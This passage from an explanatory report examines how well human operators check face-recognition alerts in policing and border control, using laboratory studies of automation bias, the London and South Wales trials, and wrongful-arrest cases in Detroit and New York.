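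Howard, another of the researchers and two colleagues had expected something like this in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*. They reasoned that false matches at strict settings would be rare but hard for people to detect, because the two faces would share features that people also notice. A strict threshold still leaves fewer errors in total, because it removes far more false matches than reviewers then miss.

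It is doubtful that reviewers became readier to say "same" when the scores were higher, which is how the paper interprets the fall in c. The reviewers saw all the pairs mixed together and did not know the scores, so they could hardly have applied a different standard to each score range. H, the share of true matches accepted, is also the same in every row because it comes from the same true pairs. When H stays fixed and F, the share of wrong matches accepted, rises, the formulas lower c by half as much as d′. Here d′ fell by 0.57 and c by 0.28, as the formulas require if the harder pairs simply looked more alike.

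A reviewer's "same" multiplies the odds that a match is correct by H ÷ F. Reviewers accepted 67% of the true pairs, so the odds rise nearly eightfold in the lowest range (67 ÷ 8.5) and just over threefold in the highest (67 ÷ 21). If half of all alerts are correct before review, about 89% of those these reviewers accept will be correct in the lowest range, and 76% in the highest.

The reviewers also rejected a third of the true matches, even though the algorithms had scored these higher than any of the false ones. That rate may not hold in an agency's own work, because the researchers chose the lowest-scoring true pairs above the strictest threshold. They also counted every "not sure" as a rejection, and three-quarters of the pairs showed different people, which may have taught reviewers to expect a mismatch.

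In the highest range, reviewers accepted about 16% to 29% of the wrong matches, depending on which algorithm had produced them.

| Algorithm | Different people wrongly accepted, highest range | d′ |
|---|---|---|
| A | about 16% | 1.31 |
| B | about 24% | 1.19 |
| C | about 29% | 1.06 |
| D | about 17% | 1.44 |

Edakoth and colleagues suggest that some algorithms suit human review better than others, perhaps because those algorithms rely on different features from the ones people use. If C relies on the same features as human reviewers, both will tend to make mistakes on the same faces. This would matter to an agency choosing between two equally accurate algorithms. But each figure in the table is based on only three pairs of faces, however many people judged them. One unusually close pair of lookalikes could account for much of C's poor result, so the experiment needs to be repeated with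 many more faces before anyone uses it to rank products.

The other limits affect the results in different directions. Because the researchers picked the most convincing pairs in each range, reviewers should do better on a typical false match from the same range. But all the photographs were sharp, evenly lit and taken from the front, which frames from a station camera rarely are. A database of 2,000 people also has fewer close lookalikes than one of 30 million. Each task involved a single pair, as at a border gate, and Edakoth and colleagues only presume that candidate lists would show the same decline. In real work, an operator also usually knows that the algorithm has found a match, which can influence the answer.

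### Examiners and super-recognisers

Trained specialists would probably have caught more of the mistakes. White and colleagues tested seven facial examiners, who compare faces in detail for investigations and courts, at the Australian passport office. The examiners were right on 69.1% of the candidate lists, about 20 points ahead of both the passport officers and the untrained people. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were so few examiners and their scores varied widely. The true average for such examiners could be anywhere from about 53% to 85%.

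The examiners did better mainly by choosing fewer wrong faces. When the applicant was on the list, they answered "not there" as often as everyone else. An agency that replaced its reviewers with examiners could therefore expect fewer false accusations, but not fewer missed matches.

It is also unclear what made them better. The office had no formal test for choosing them, though people who were good at the work may have stayed in it. They also discussed cases with colleagues and received feedback, both of which have improved accuracy in other experiments. Training can help, but some methods that professional guidelines recommend did not improve accuracy in tests.

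A larger experiment in 2018 compared super-recognisers, who have an exceptional natural ability to recognise faces, with facial examiners, 53 fingerprint examiners and 31 students. According to UNSW (2018), the Australian university where White works, the researchers chose extremely difficult pairs of faces, and the trained facial examiners did best as a group. Merino and colleagues report that the students' median accuracy was 68%. The most advanced algorithm in the test was as accurate as the best people.

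Combining one examiner's answers with that algorithm's gave a perfect score, according to UNSW's *Combining the facial recognition decisions of humans and computers* (2018). This doesn't show that an operator checking alerts will do equally well, because the examiner and the algorithm judged every pair independently before the researchers combined their answers. An operator on a live system sees only the pairs that the algorithm has already accepted, so cannot recover a match it missed. *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* argues that people in such teams probably contributed mainly by recovering missed matches. A person can easily see that a mask or an injury has lowered the algorithm's score, but may struggle to tell apart two strangers who look alike.

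Examiners also need time and good pictures. They are trained to compare facial features one by one instead of relying on their overall impression, which takes longer than a glance. UNSW's *study forensic examiners pass face matching test* (2015) describes an experiment in which 27 examiners had two seconds per pair in some tests and 30 in others. They outperformed untrained people, and White and colleagues note that examiners' advantage is clearest with more time and good images.

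Merino and colleagues describe a Swedish-led experiment in which 17 forensic experts compared studio photographs with surveillance pictures of varying quality. The experts were right 94% to 99% of the time with the best surveillance pictures, but only 45% to 54% with the worst. Covering part of the face seems to reduce experts' advantage less than poor image quality does. Noyes (2025), in *A Forensic Facial Examiner and Professional Team Advantage*, tested 61 examiners and 39 professional teams on masked faces and found that both still had an advantage.

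An examiner's skill can therefore help an investigator who has a clear custody photograph and several hours to work. An operator in a van has a video frame and perhaps 20 seconds, and a person with natural talent may be the better choice for that job. White and colleagues recommend testing staff on realistic tasks before assigning them to the work, because ability varies widely. Individual scores among the passport staff ranged from 20% to 85%.

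### When one answer is rare

In most laboratory tests, half the pairs match. Mismatches are usually rarer in real work. Nearly every traveller at a border desk is the person in the passport, so an officer may go weeks without seeing an impostor. White and colleagues cite a 2014 experiment by Papesh and Goldinger, *Infrequent identity mismatches are frequently undetected*, which used a task like checking photo identity at a secure entrance. People detected mismatches less accurately when only 10% of the pairs were mismatches.

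Signal detection theory gives one explanation, in which people see as well as before but demand less evidence for the common answer. If an operator wants as many right answers as possible, and both kinds of mistake matter equally, the best criterion is

c = ln(share of different-person pairs ÷ share of same-person pairs) ÷ d′

where ln is the natural logarithm. The table applies this to an operator with a d′ of 2, the same as Ana and Ben in the earlier example.

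| Share of pairs that show different people | Best c | Wrong matches accepted | True matches rejected | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% (Western Australia's trial) | −1.7 | 77% | 0.3% | 97% |
| 10% (the laboratory task) | −1.1 | 54% | 2% | 93% |
| 50% (a standard test) | 0 | 16% | 16% | 84% |
| 91% (South Wales, 2017–18) | +1.2 | 2% | 56% | 94% |

When 3% of pairs are mismatches, the operator with the highest score, 97%, accepts three-quarters of the wrong matches. He would score almost as well by accepting every pair. At a desk where 10% of pairs are mismatches, Ben would be right 93% of the time and Ana only 84%, so a manager who ranked them by percentage correct would promote Ben, even though he accepts half of all wrong matches.

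Operators may be wrong to treat both errors as equally serious. To justify a neutral criterion in Western Australia, wrongly accepting a match would have to be about 32 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one. It may well be if acceptance leads straight to an arrest and rejection only lets someone with an unpaid fine go, but the figure is harder to defend if acceptance leads only to a polite question.

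The last row shows the opposite danger. When nearly all alerts are wrong, an operator who takes those odds into account rejects more than half of the correct ones. Correct matches are also rare in the candidate lists that passport officers check. White and colleagues quote an estimate that one passport application in 400 is fraudulent. An officer who checks 60 lists a day would come across a fraudulent application about once every seven working days, and would answer "not there" to almost all the other lists.

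Based on the experiment on rare mismatches, White and colleagues suggest that officers in such a job would perform substantially worse than those in the researchers' own test, where half the lists contained the applicant. The inference is plausible but indirect, because matches, not mismatches, are rare in the passport office. Officers there would probably miss more frauds but make fewer false accusations, so overall accuracy could even rise. The researchers suggest testing this by inserting known matches into real candidate lists.

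The effect also depends on operators knowing roughly how often each answer is right. A border officer learns this from thousands of ordinary travellers, but an operator who has seen only a dozen alerts may still be relying on what the force told him or on his experience with an older system. Poorer detection alone doesn't mean that only the criterion has moved, because someone who expects every pair to match may look less carefully, which would also lower d′.

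### Attention over a shift

People who watch for rare events tend to notice fewer of them as time passes, an effect psychologists call the vigilance decrement. Barry Norton of the video-software company Milestone Systems writes that a British government security centre found that operators' concentration can start to decline after 20 to 30 minutes of continuous monitoring. He also describes a study in *Applied Ergonomics* in which 42 professional CCTV operators detected about half of the behaviours they were looking for in a 90-minute video task.

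Norton's company sells software meant to relieve such operators, so he has a commercial interest in the problem. His second figure also doesn't show a decline by itself, because operators who missed half the behaviours throughout would get the same total as operators who began well and finished badly. Researchers have to compare the first half-hour with the last to tell the two apart.

Watching video for suspicious behaviour also differs from checking a match. CCTV operators have to notice events without a prompt, whereas a face-matching system signals its alerts with a sound or a picture on the screen. Declining attention should therefore most impair the officers who scan the crowd themselves, including for wanted people the system has missed. For an operator in the van, the risk is a slower response or a less careful check when an alert finally arrives.

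By contrast, an examiner who reads candidate lists compares faces all day. The students in White and colleagues' first experiment judged 300 lists in about 50 minutes, or six a minute, with only two short breaks, so tiredness may explain some of their mistakes. The volunteers who tested the commercial algorithms judged only 12 pairs, and most finished within ten minutes. Their error rate on the hardest pairs was 21% even though they had barely started, so an operator in the sixth hour of a shift could do worse.

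Operators can also face a rare wrong alert late in a long shift. Western Australia's trial produced nine wrong alerts in 100 deployments, so an operator might work ten shifts without seeing one, then get one at the end of the eleventh. The trial produced about three alerts per deployment, too few for the force to tell from its own log whether operators judge late alerts less accurately than early ones.

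## When do operators trust the system's match too much?

Most of the tests described so far asked people to compare two faces without knowing an algorithm's result. Operators usually do know it, because an alert means the system has matched the faces. People show automation bias when they do worse after seeing a wrong result than they do with no result. They can also trust a system too little and reject correct results, and experiments often find both problems in the same group.

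### How a verdict changes the answer

In *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, Fysh and Bindemann (2018) ran three experiments modelled on automated passport gates, each with 30 students. Every student compared 210 pairs of faces, only 15 of which showed different people. Each pair appeared beside a green label reading "same", a red one reading "different" or a yellow one reading "unresolved". The labels were right for 60% of pairs, wrong for 20% and unresolved for the other 20%. In the first experiment, the researchers told students that some labels were wrong and to ignore all the labels. In the second, they told students to check each pair carefully before answering.

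| Instruction and type of pair | Correct answers with a right label | With "unresolved" | With a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the labels, same person | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the labels, different people | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check carefully, same person | 85% | 74% | 66% |
| Check carefully, different people | 70% | 69% | 48% |

The labels affected students who were trying to ignore them, and had a larger effect on students who were checking them. In the second experiment, students accepted 31% of impostors when the label gave no verdict and 52% when it wrongly read "same". A correct "different" label hardly helped them.

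In the third experiment, students first saw 140 correctly labelled pairs, meant to build their trust in the labels, and learned the right answer after each of the first 70. Some labels in the last 70 pairs were wrong. In this last block, students did 25 percentage points worse with wrong labels than with right ones when the faces showed the same person, and 39 points worse when they showed different people. The 39-point figure is rough because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people in that block. On wrongly labelled pairs overall, these students did significantly worse than those in the first experiment, but not significantly worse than those in the second.

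Howard and colleagues (2020) showed people 12 pairs of faces with verdicts from a fictitious system that was right half the time. According to Carragher and Hancock's summary in *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks* (2022), people's ratings of how alike the faces looked moved towards the verdict, whether it was right or wrong. The same happened when people believed the verdict came from another person, so the bias may come as much from being given an answer first as from trusting machines.

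In signal detection terms, a "same" verdict from the system lowers the operator's criterion, c, and a "different" verdict raises it. If an experiment contains equal numbers of each, the two shifts can cancel, and the average c may not change even though people lean towards the system's answer every time. On a live watchlist desk, every alert is a "same" verdict, so the shifts all lower c.

Both fictitious systems were much less accurate than a real one. Fysh and Bindemann's labels were right 75% of the time when they gave an answer, about as often as the students were right without help. The researchers also chose which pairs to mislabel regardless of how alike the faces were, whereas a real algorithm makes its false matches on the closest lookalikes. Neither study measured how well the same people did without verdicts, so neither could show whether a system helped them overall.

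### Teams that do worse than the system alone

Carragher and Hancock addressed these problems in five online experiments with British residents. Participants judged 84 pairs alone and then another 84 with the computer's answer shown on screen. Control groups saw the word "offline" instead, and their accuracy did not change. The answers came from a real algorithm that had classified all 168 pairs correctly, so the researchers created errors by reversing some of its answers. In most of the experiments, they chose pairs that were hardest for the algorithm.

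| Version of the system | System alone | People alone | People with the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy known, bare verdict | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Accuracy known, verdict with similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accuracy known | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Accuracy not known | 92.9% | 74.3% | 81.2% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |
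| Poor system, accuracy known | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Poor system, accuracy not known | 54.8% | 76.0% | 75.0% |

An accurate system improved people's scores by 7 to 10 points, but no group did as well on average as the system it was using. In the first row, the system made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the average person using it made 14. At least 12 of those 14 came from overturning the system's correct verdicts, even though participants knew the system was right 97.6% of the time.

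They also accepted wrong verdicts. In the same experiment, a wrong verdict lowered accuracy by 5 points on pairs that showed the same person and by 15 points on pairs that showed different people. A correct verdict raised accuracy by 14 and 3 points respectively. The figures for wrong verdicts come from only four pairs of faces, so they could easily differ with other faces.

Even a system's obvious mistakes can mislead people. Carragher and Hancock expected participants to catch such mistakes and tested this with a system that was wrong only on pairs that at least 89% of people judge correctly unaided. Participants became less accurate on those pairs when the system was wrong, and they did no better overall than participants whose system was wrong on hard pairs. People may be better at catching grosser errors, which the experiment did not include. Fysh and Bindemann, for example, mention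 reports of passport gates mistaking men for women.

The poor system did not reduce people's accuracy, even when they did not know how bad it was. Carragher and Hancock find this encouraging, because it suggests that people noticed its errors and discounted its advice. But people could also have produced this result by following the poor system as readily as the good one. The poor system gave 46 right verdicts and 38 wrong ones. In the first experiment, a right verdict raised accuracy by about 9 points on average, and a wrong one lowered it by about 10. If the poor system's verdicts had the same effects, overall accuracy would change by less than half a point.

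Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025), in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, recorded people's answers before and after they saw the system's verdict, so we can count separately how often they rejected correct verdicts and how often they accepted wrong ones. The 129 American participants judged 78 pairs with a system they knew was 92.3% accurate, and their accuracy rose from 65.3% to 78.9% after they saw its verdicts. Calculations from the published counts show that participants who first answered wrongly switched to the system's correct answer only about half the time. Those who first answered correctly gave up the right answer about 40% of the time when the system contradicted them. They were therefore only slightly more likely to switch when the system was right than when it was wrong.

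The average participant made about 16 mistakes, overruling around 12 of the system's correct verdicts and accepting around four of its wrong ones. The system made six mistakes on its own, so participants corrected fewer than two and added about 12.

Participants' doubts about their own answers had more influence on whether they switched. When they had been guessing, they changed to the system's answer on about 30% of pairs where it was right and 33% where it was wrong. When they had felt certain, both figures were about 7%, but 26% of the first answers they felt certain of were wrong.

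### Does more trust do harm?

Whether an operator should give way to the system in a disagreement depends on which of them is more likely to be right. If s is the share of the system's verdicts that are correct, h is the operator's own accuracy and their errors are independent, then

chance that the system is right when they disagree = s(1 − h) ÷ [s(1 − h) + h(1 − s)]

The table shows the formula's results for two laboratory systems and two police systems. The police results are for a hypothetical operator who judges 80% of pairs correctly.

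| System | Verdicts that are correct | Operator's own accuracy | Chance that the system is right when they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fysh and Bindemann's labels | 75% | about 75% | 50% |
| System in the 2024 trust experiment | 95% | 82% | 80% |
| Western Australia's face alerts | 97% | 80% | 89% |
| South Wales face alerts, 2017–18 | 9% | 80% | 2% |

The second row comes from *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, by Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, which tested directly whether trust helps. The 160 American participants judged 40 pairs alone and 40 with a system they knew was 95% accurate, and their average score rose from 82.2% to 91.3%. Beforehand, 130 had said they trusted the system to help and 30 had said they did not. The typical trusting participant gained 10 points, compared with about six for the others.

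However, participants who trusted the system were worse at catching its mistakes. Each participant saw two pairs with wrong verdicts. Those who trusted the system answered correctly on 53% of these pairs, compared with 67% for those who did not. Without a verdict, both groups judged such pairs correctly about 78% of the time. So wrong verdicts also swayed those who did not trust the system, but less often.

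The agency's reason for having an operator determines which result matters more. A participant who accepted every verdict would have scored 95%, above the average of either group, but would have caught none of the system's mistakes. An agency that only wants the most right answers could therefore do without the operator. If it wants someone to catch the system's errors, distrust has some value, but a distrustful operator may also overturn more correct verdicts. At a border, that means delaying genuine travellers and letting in impostors whom the gate had rightly refused.

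Fifteen of the 160 people scored 100% with the system, by accepting all 38 correct verdicts and rejecting both wrong ones. They had been somewhat better than average without help. In the study, high scores with the system were associated with trust in it as well as with skill. Some of the fifteen were probably lucky, though, because there were only two mistakes to find.

Another 37 participants scored 95%, the same as the system. Eight of them had accepted every verdict. Another eight had corrected both of the system's mistakes but overturned two correct verdicts. A manager who saw only the scores would think these two groups had worked the same way.

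The evidence that trust made people accept more mistakes is weaker than the evidence for the gain in accuracy. The comparison was exploratory, included only 30 distrustful people and was barely statistically significant (p = 0.044). Participants also chose their own level of trust, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. Fysh and Bindemann's third experiment avoids this second problem because the researchers created the trust. Students in that experiment were worse at resisting wrong labels than students told to ignore the labels, and no better on correctly labelled pairs.

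The two studies can both be right. Trust should raise accuracy when the system is much better than the operator, as it was in the 2024 experiment. When the system and operator are equally good, as in Fysh and Bindemann's experiment, trust can do little to raise accuracy and still makes the operator more likely to accept errors. Trust is therefore harmful when operators ignore how often the system's verdicts are right, but more trust is not harmful in general.

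An operator can easily get s wrong. For a live alert, s is the positive predictive value, the probability that the alert is correct, but a supplier's claim of 99.9% accuracy may refer to pairs of photographs. An operator who assumed that each alert had a 99.9% chance of being correct could accept far too many.

### Rare mismatches and short looks

In most of these experiments, half the pairs showed different people. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024), in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches*, made mismatches rare, as they are at a border. They showed Londoners 160 pairs of male faces, 16 of which showed different people. The system was right about every pair, and the participants knew that its accuracy on similar tests was over 99.9%. Participants first judged each pair without help, then again with the system's output. 54 of them saw a similarity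 score, rescaled so that 0.5 was the threshold for a match, and the other 56 saw only "match" or "mismatch".

Anyone could have scored 100% by copying the system, but nobody did. Sensitivity (d′) improved by about the same amount in both groups, but people who saw the bare verdict leaned further towards answering "same", so they made more errors on mismatches. This bias appeared within the first 40 pairs and affected even the answers they gave before seeing the verdict. A long run of "match" verdicts may therefore have changed how they judged the next pair, as well as whether they agreed with the system about the last one.

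People who saw the score also became much more confident when it was far from the threshold, but only slightly more confident when it was close. People who saw only the verdict changed their confidence by about the same amount on every pair, including those that were hardest for the system.

The bare verdict may not have caused the bias. Mueller and colleagues also tested 111 people who knew nothing of any system. These people leaned towards "same" about as much as those who saw the bare verdict. Matches were just as common for them, so the rarity of mismatches could explain most of the bias, and the similarity score may have reduced it. The comparison is imperfect because the 111 people rated how similar each pair was before judging it. Since the system never made a mistake, the study can't show whether a score helps people catch errors.

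Time pressure also makes people depend more on the system. Hua and colleagues showed participants each pair of faces for two, five or ten seconds, then removed the faces before the participants answered. Participants changed their answer after seeing the system's verdict on 17.7% of the two-second pairs and 14.8% of the ten-second pairs. With the verdict, they were right on 77.6% of the two-second pairs and 79.8% of the ten-second pairs, so it made up for most of the lost viewing time.

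Hurried people gave worse first answers, so an accurate system's answers differed from theirs more often, and they had more occasions to switch. The extra changes therefore do not necessarily mean that they trusted the system more.

The researchers had predicted that people in a hurry would accept more of the system's mistakes, but found no statistically significant increase. On the pairs that the system got wrong, its verdict reduced the number of right answers by 44% after two seconds, 45% after five and 31% after ten. That pattern is consistent with the prediction, and the system made only two mistakes at each speed, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference. The experiment may also exaggerate how much operators depend on the verdict, because participants could not look at the faces again, as an operator in a van usually can if there is time.

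### Deference and doubt in the London trials

Fussey, Davies and Innes, in *‘Assisted’ Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, drew on data from the two major British police trials of live face matching, in London and South Wales. In London, officers judged 26 of 42 alerts credible enough to try to stop the person, according to the extract in *UK Report on Facial Recognition AGAIN notes need for trained human operators*. Fussey and colleagues describe the officers' deference to the algorithm as largely habitual but stress that some officers were sceptical.

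The London observations also led to *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019). A news article about it by Davies (2019) reports that the researchers attended six of the ten trials, and that only eight of the 42 matches could be judged correct with "absolute confidence". The article also repeats the claim that 81% of the people flagged were innocent, but this figure counts the other 34 matches as wrong, and some may have been correct matches that nobody could confirm. *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases* (Thompson, 2019) reports that the Metropolitan Police attacked the findings.

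Officers normally have to stop a person to confirm who he is, so all eight confirmed matches were probably among the 26 alerts that officers acted on. If so, the officers' check raised the share of confirmed matches from 19% of all alerts to 31% of those they acted on. They would also have acted on 18 of the 34 unconfirmed alerts, or 53%. By comparison, untrained volunteers in Edakoth and colleagues' experiment accepted 21% of the most convincing false matches when they did not know the algorithm's verdict.

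That comparison may make the officers look worse than they were. The volunteers had sharp, evenly lit photographs and no time limit. Some of the 18 alerts may have been correct. Officers also need less certainty to ask a man his name than to say that two photographs show the same person, so they could accept an alert without believing it.

Their working practice did favour stopping people, though. When London operators disagreed about an alert, they always tried to stop the person, whereas operators in South Wales did not. Fussey and Murray called this tendency a "presumption to intervene", according to Computer Weekly's *How police live facial recognition subtly reconfigures suspicion*. Suppose two operators judge independently and each would wrongly accept 20% of false alerts. A team that acts when either operator accepts an alert will act on 36% of the false ones, compared with 4% for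 a team that requires both to agree, though the second team will also miss more of the people it is looking for.

Officers' trust in the system also changed as they used it. The South Wales operator who was frustrated by a lack of correct alerts began to trust the alerts he did receive less. In London, operators first judged an alert to be wrong on the third day the researchers observed, and they rejected alerts slightly more often after that.

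One London alert shows how little time there can be for a check. In December 2018, the officer judging the images decided almost instantly that they matched. The radios in the van had failed, and the officer ran after the man, who had already crossed most of Leicester Square. He was the wrong man. On reflection, the two pictures clearly differed in eye colour, and only the watchlist photograph showed moles.

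Automation bias may have contributed to that mistake, but so may haste, and a single field note isn't enough to tell them apart. The 42 alerts also can't show how often officers would have chosen to stop the same people without the system's verdict. They do show that trained officers using a real system sometimes deferred to it and sometimes resisted it, as participants did in the laboratory.

### How one workplace can ignore alerts and still trust matches too much

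Operators seem to learn how far to trust a system from the errors they notice. They have little reason to suspect the next alert when nearly every one is correct, as in Western Australia's trial, but soon learn to expect mistakes when most are wrong, as in South Wales in 2017–18. An operator who receives both reliable and unreliable alerts could develop both habits. For example, control room staff might dismiss repeated number-plate alerts unread but accept face alerts at a glance.

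The cost of a miss also affects what operators do. If a needless stop and a missed suspect each have a cost, it is worth stopping someone when

chance that the alert is correct > cost of a needless stop ÷ (cost of a needless stop + cost of a miss)

If missing a suspect is nine times as bad as stopping someone needlessly, the operator should act on any alert with more than a 10% chance of being correct. If the two errors are equally bad, the operator should act only when the chance is above 50%. Suppose two alerts each have a 20% chance of being correct, one for a suspected bomber and one for a man with an unpaid fine. An operator might sensibly act on the first and dismiss the second. An observer might see too much trust followed by neglect, although the operator applied the same rule to both.

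Operators may weigh these harms differently from the public. An operator who lets a dangerous man walk past could face an inquiry, while a needless stop mostly harms the person stopped. Operators therefore have a reason to accept weak matches for serious offences even when they have little faith in the system.

When time is short, an operator has to decide without a proper comparison. If four alerts arrive together, he may leave three unopened and, without studying the faces, accept the fourth because its score is high or the offence is serious. Time pressure then causes both the ignored alerts and the careless acceptance.

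What operators can learn depends on which errors they see. Officers who act on a false alert in the street usually discover the mistake within minutes, but they don't find out about alerts they wrongly dismissed. At a passport gate, officers meet the genuine travellers the gate refuses but not the impostors it accepts. They could therefore come to wave refused travellers through with hardly a look, while never questioning the people the gate accepts. Fysh and Bindemann note that one officer may have to supervise up to seven gates, which leaves little time for closer checks.

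An investigator who picks the wrong face from a candidate list may not learn of the mistake for weeks. If nobody checks the match against other evidence, the first person able to point out the error may be the one police have arrested.

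## What has gone wrong when the human check failed?

Police in the United States and Britain have arrested innocent people after a search of stored photographs returned the wrong face. At least two people could have stopped each error before the arrest. An examiner has to choose the face from the candidate list, an investigator has to accept that choice, and in many American cases a witness then picks the same person from a photo line-up.

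### Robert Williams, ninth on a list of 243

In 2019, Detroit police had surveillance video of a suspected shoplifter. Michigan State Police searched a frame from it against about 49 million photographs, and the software returned 243 candidates. According to Argueta and colleagues, the examiner chose the ninth, an outdated driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams. Investigators put the photograph in a line-up, a witness picked it, and police arrested Williams, who was not the person in the video.

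The examiner had the first chance to stop the error. The list held the 243 closest faces out of 49 million, or about one in 200,000, so it was bound to contain many lookalikes and may not have included the right person. Spending ten seconds on each face would have taken 40 minutes. Overload is therefore plausible, and the list was more than twice as long as any that Heyer and colleagues tested. But an examiner who chose the ninth face may never have looked at the other 234. The examiner could also have chosen early because they trusted the ranking or found the ninth face convincing.

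The investigators had the next chance to catch the error. They could have compared the video with a recent picture of Williams, or looked for anything else that connected him to the shop, before they showed his old photograph to a witness.

Williams is one of three people, all Black, whom Detroit police wrongly arrested after a face search. They sued, and a 2024 settlement led the city to tighten its rules, according to Biometric Update's *Tighter policies lead to fewer facial recognition searches for Detroit police* (2026). The department's first policy, written in 2019, already said that a match could not be the only basis for an arrest. That rule doesn't help much if police are allowed to count a line-up built around the match as a second piece of evidence.

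### Facts that did not fit

Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff for robbery and carjacking in 2023, when she was eight months pregnant, and held her for 11 hours. Argueta and colleagues report that she was also eight months pregnant at the time of the crime, and that the victim did not mention a pregnancy when describing the culprit.

The search had returned an old booking photograph of Woodruff. Investigators had a newer driving-licence photograph but put an older one in the line-up, and the victim picked it. Prosecutors later dropped the charges. An officer who had met Woodruff, or asked the victim one more question, could have seen the problem and stopped the arrest without any skill at comparing faces.

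New York police arrested Trevis Williams, who has no connection to the Detroit case, in April 2025 over a public-lewdness incident in Manhattan. He says he is 6 feet 2 inches tall and the man they wanted was 5 feet 6. According to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*, police held him for two days. His lawyer says prosecutors continued the case after the defence told them it had evidence he had been nowhere near the scene. A witness can easily misjudge height by an inch or two, but an eight-inch difference should have made an investigator doubt the match.

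McConvey (2026) reports in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* that police in Jacksonville, Florida, made several wrongful arrests after treating candidates from facial recognition searches as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest. In Britain, Big Brother Watch lists the wrongful arrests of Alvi Choudhury, whom police held for nine hours, and of a roofer from Harlesden in London, who had to go to court. These details don't show which check failed, so the two British cases can't be classified.

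In another New York case, a police investigator bypassed the police department's own examiners by asking a Fire Department official to search for a pro-Palestinian demonstrator with Clearview AI, which searches more than 70 billion images. The examiners had no chance to reject the match if it was wrong. A judge found that the request clearly broke police policy, according to Biometric Update's *NYPD facial recognition oversight gaps exposed after 26,000 searches*.

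| Case | Missed chance to stop the error | Best description |
|---|---|---|
| Robert Williams, Detroit | Rejecting all 243 candidates; seeking other evidence before the line-up | Poor investigation, possibly with overload or over-trust |
| Porcha Woodruff, Detroit | Noticing the pregnancy; using the newer photograph | Poor investigation |
| Trevis Williams, New York | Comparing heights; following up the defence's evidence | Poor investigation, which continued after the arrest |
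| Jacksonville arrests | Investigating the candidate before the arrest | Over-trust and a skipped step |
| Demonstrator, New York | Sending the search to the police's own examiners | A skipped step |

None of these cases is evidence of alert fatigue. To show fatigue, a court or an auditor would need to know how many searches the examiner had done and whether their care had declined. Wrongful arrests are also an unlikely place to find it, because each begins with someone accepting a match rather than dismissing one.

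### How a witness can repeat the algorithm's mistake

A witness may repeat an algorithm's mistake because both respond to likeness. If the algorithm has searched millions of faces for the one most like the culprit's, any innocent person it finds will look like him, and the witness may then choose that person too. The witness's choice is therefore less independent than it seems, even though the witness saw the culprit and the algorithm did not.

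The line-up experiment by Argueta and colleagues tested this. Its 104 students learned each man's face by sorting eight pictures into those that showed him and those that did not, until they had sorted them all correctly. They then judged six photographs one at a time, under instructions adapted from a protocol that police and prosecutors use in Portland, Oregon.

One picture showed the "suspect", either the right man or the algorithm's closest lookalike. The other five showed fillers, people whom the police know to be innocent. The researchers used the same five fillers whichever suspect they showed. They chose the faces that ranked 21st to 25th in likeness to the right man in the collection of 5,000 photographs.

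| Who the "suspect" was | Students who picked the suspect | Who picked a filler | Who picked nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right man | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Closest lookalike among 500 | 8% | 32% | 60% |
| Closest lookalike among 5,000 | 9% | 34% | 57% |
| Closest lookalike among 24,000 | 20% | 42% | 38% |

A fair line-up protects an innocent suspect by spreading witnesses' mistakes evenly among its members. If witnesses who choose wrongly choose at random, one in six of them, or 17%, will pick the suspect. With the two smaller collections, about 20% of the students who picked anybody picked the lookalike, which is close to 17%. With the largest, 32% did. The line-up protected the lookalike less well in that case because he resembled the culprit more closely than the fillers did.

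A witness's pick is weaker evidence when the lookalike comes from a larger collection. Students picked the right man 55% of the time, which is 6.7 times as often as they picked the lookalike from the smallest collection but only 2.7 times as often as they picked the one from the largest. Suppose a lead from a face search has a 20% chance of being right. A witness's pick would raise that chance to 63% with the smallest collection but only to 40% with the largest. An investigator who assumed that both line-ups were equally good evidence would be much too confident in a pick from the one that used the largest collection.

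Students who picked somebody from the line-up rated their confidence at 7.5 out of 10 on average when the right man was present, and 6.2 when it held the lookalike from the largest collection. A confident witness is therefore more likely to be right, but the difference is too small for police to rely on with any one witness.

These numbers are rough. Students picked the lookalike from the largest collection in 21 of 104 line-ups, and those line-ups involved only six men, so one or two very close lookalikes could have produced much of the increase. The ratio of 2.7 is even less certain, because different students saw the line-ups with the right man and those with the lookalike from the largest collection. Argueta and colleagues expect a greater effect with a database of 49 million, which is reasonable, but nobody has measured it. They also doubt that having a trained examiner choose the suspect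 from the top candidates would remove the effect, because in a large database all the top candidates look like the culprit.

Old photographs may add to the problem. Students sometimes rejected genuine pictures of the man because his hair was different, although the researchers noticed this informally and did not measure it. An innocent person's old licence photograph could resemble the culprit because of a hairstyle the innocent person no longer has.

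Argueta and colleagues question whether police should use such images in line-ups at all, and whether a line-up alone should count as probable cause. The second doubt follows more directly from their results. An Indiana law in effect since 2026 bars police from holding a line-up after a face search unless other evidence also points to the suspect. Such a law might have prevented Robert Williams's arrest by forcing investigators to look for evidence besides his face.

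When a witness picks the wrong person, the error can take a long time to correct. Argueta and colleagues include Chris Gatlin in their list of wrongful arrests. He went free 17 months after the victim raised doubts, according to the headline of the Fox 2 news report they cite.

### The New York audit

New York police policy requires a second examiner to review the comparison and a supervisor to approve it before an investigator receives a candidate. In November 2026, the city's inspector general for the police reported that the department had "largely" complied with the city's surveillance law but had broken some of its own policies.

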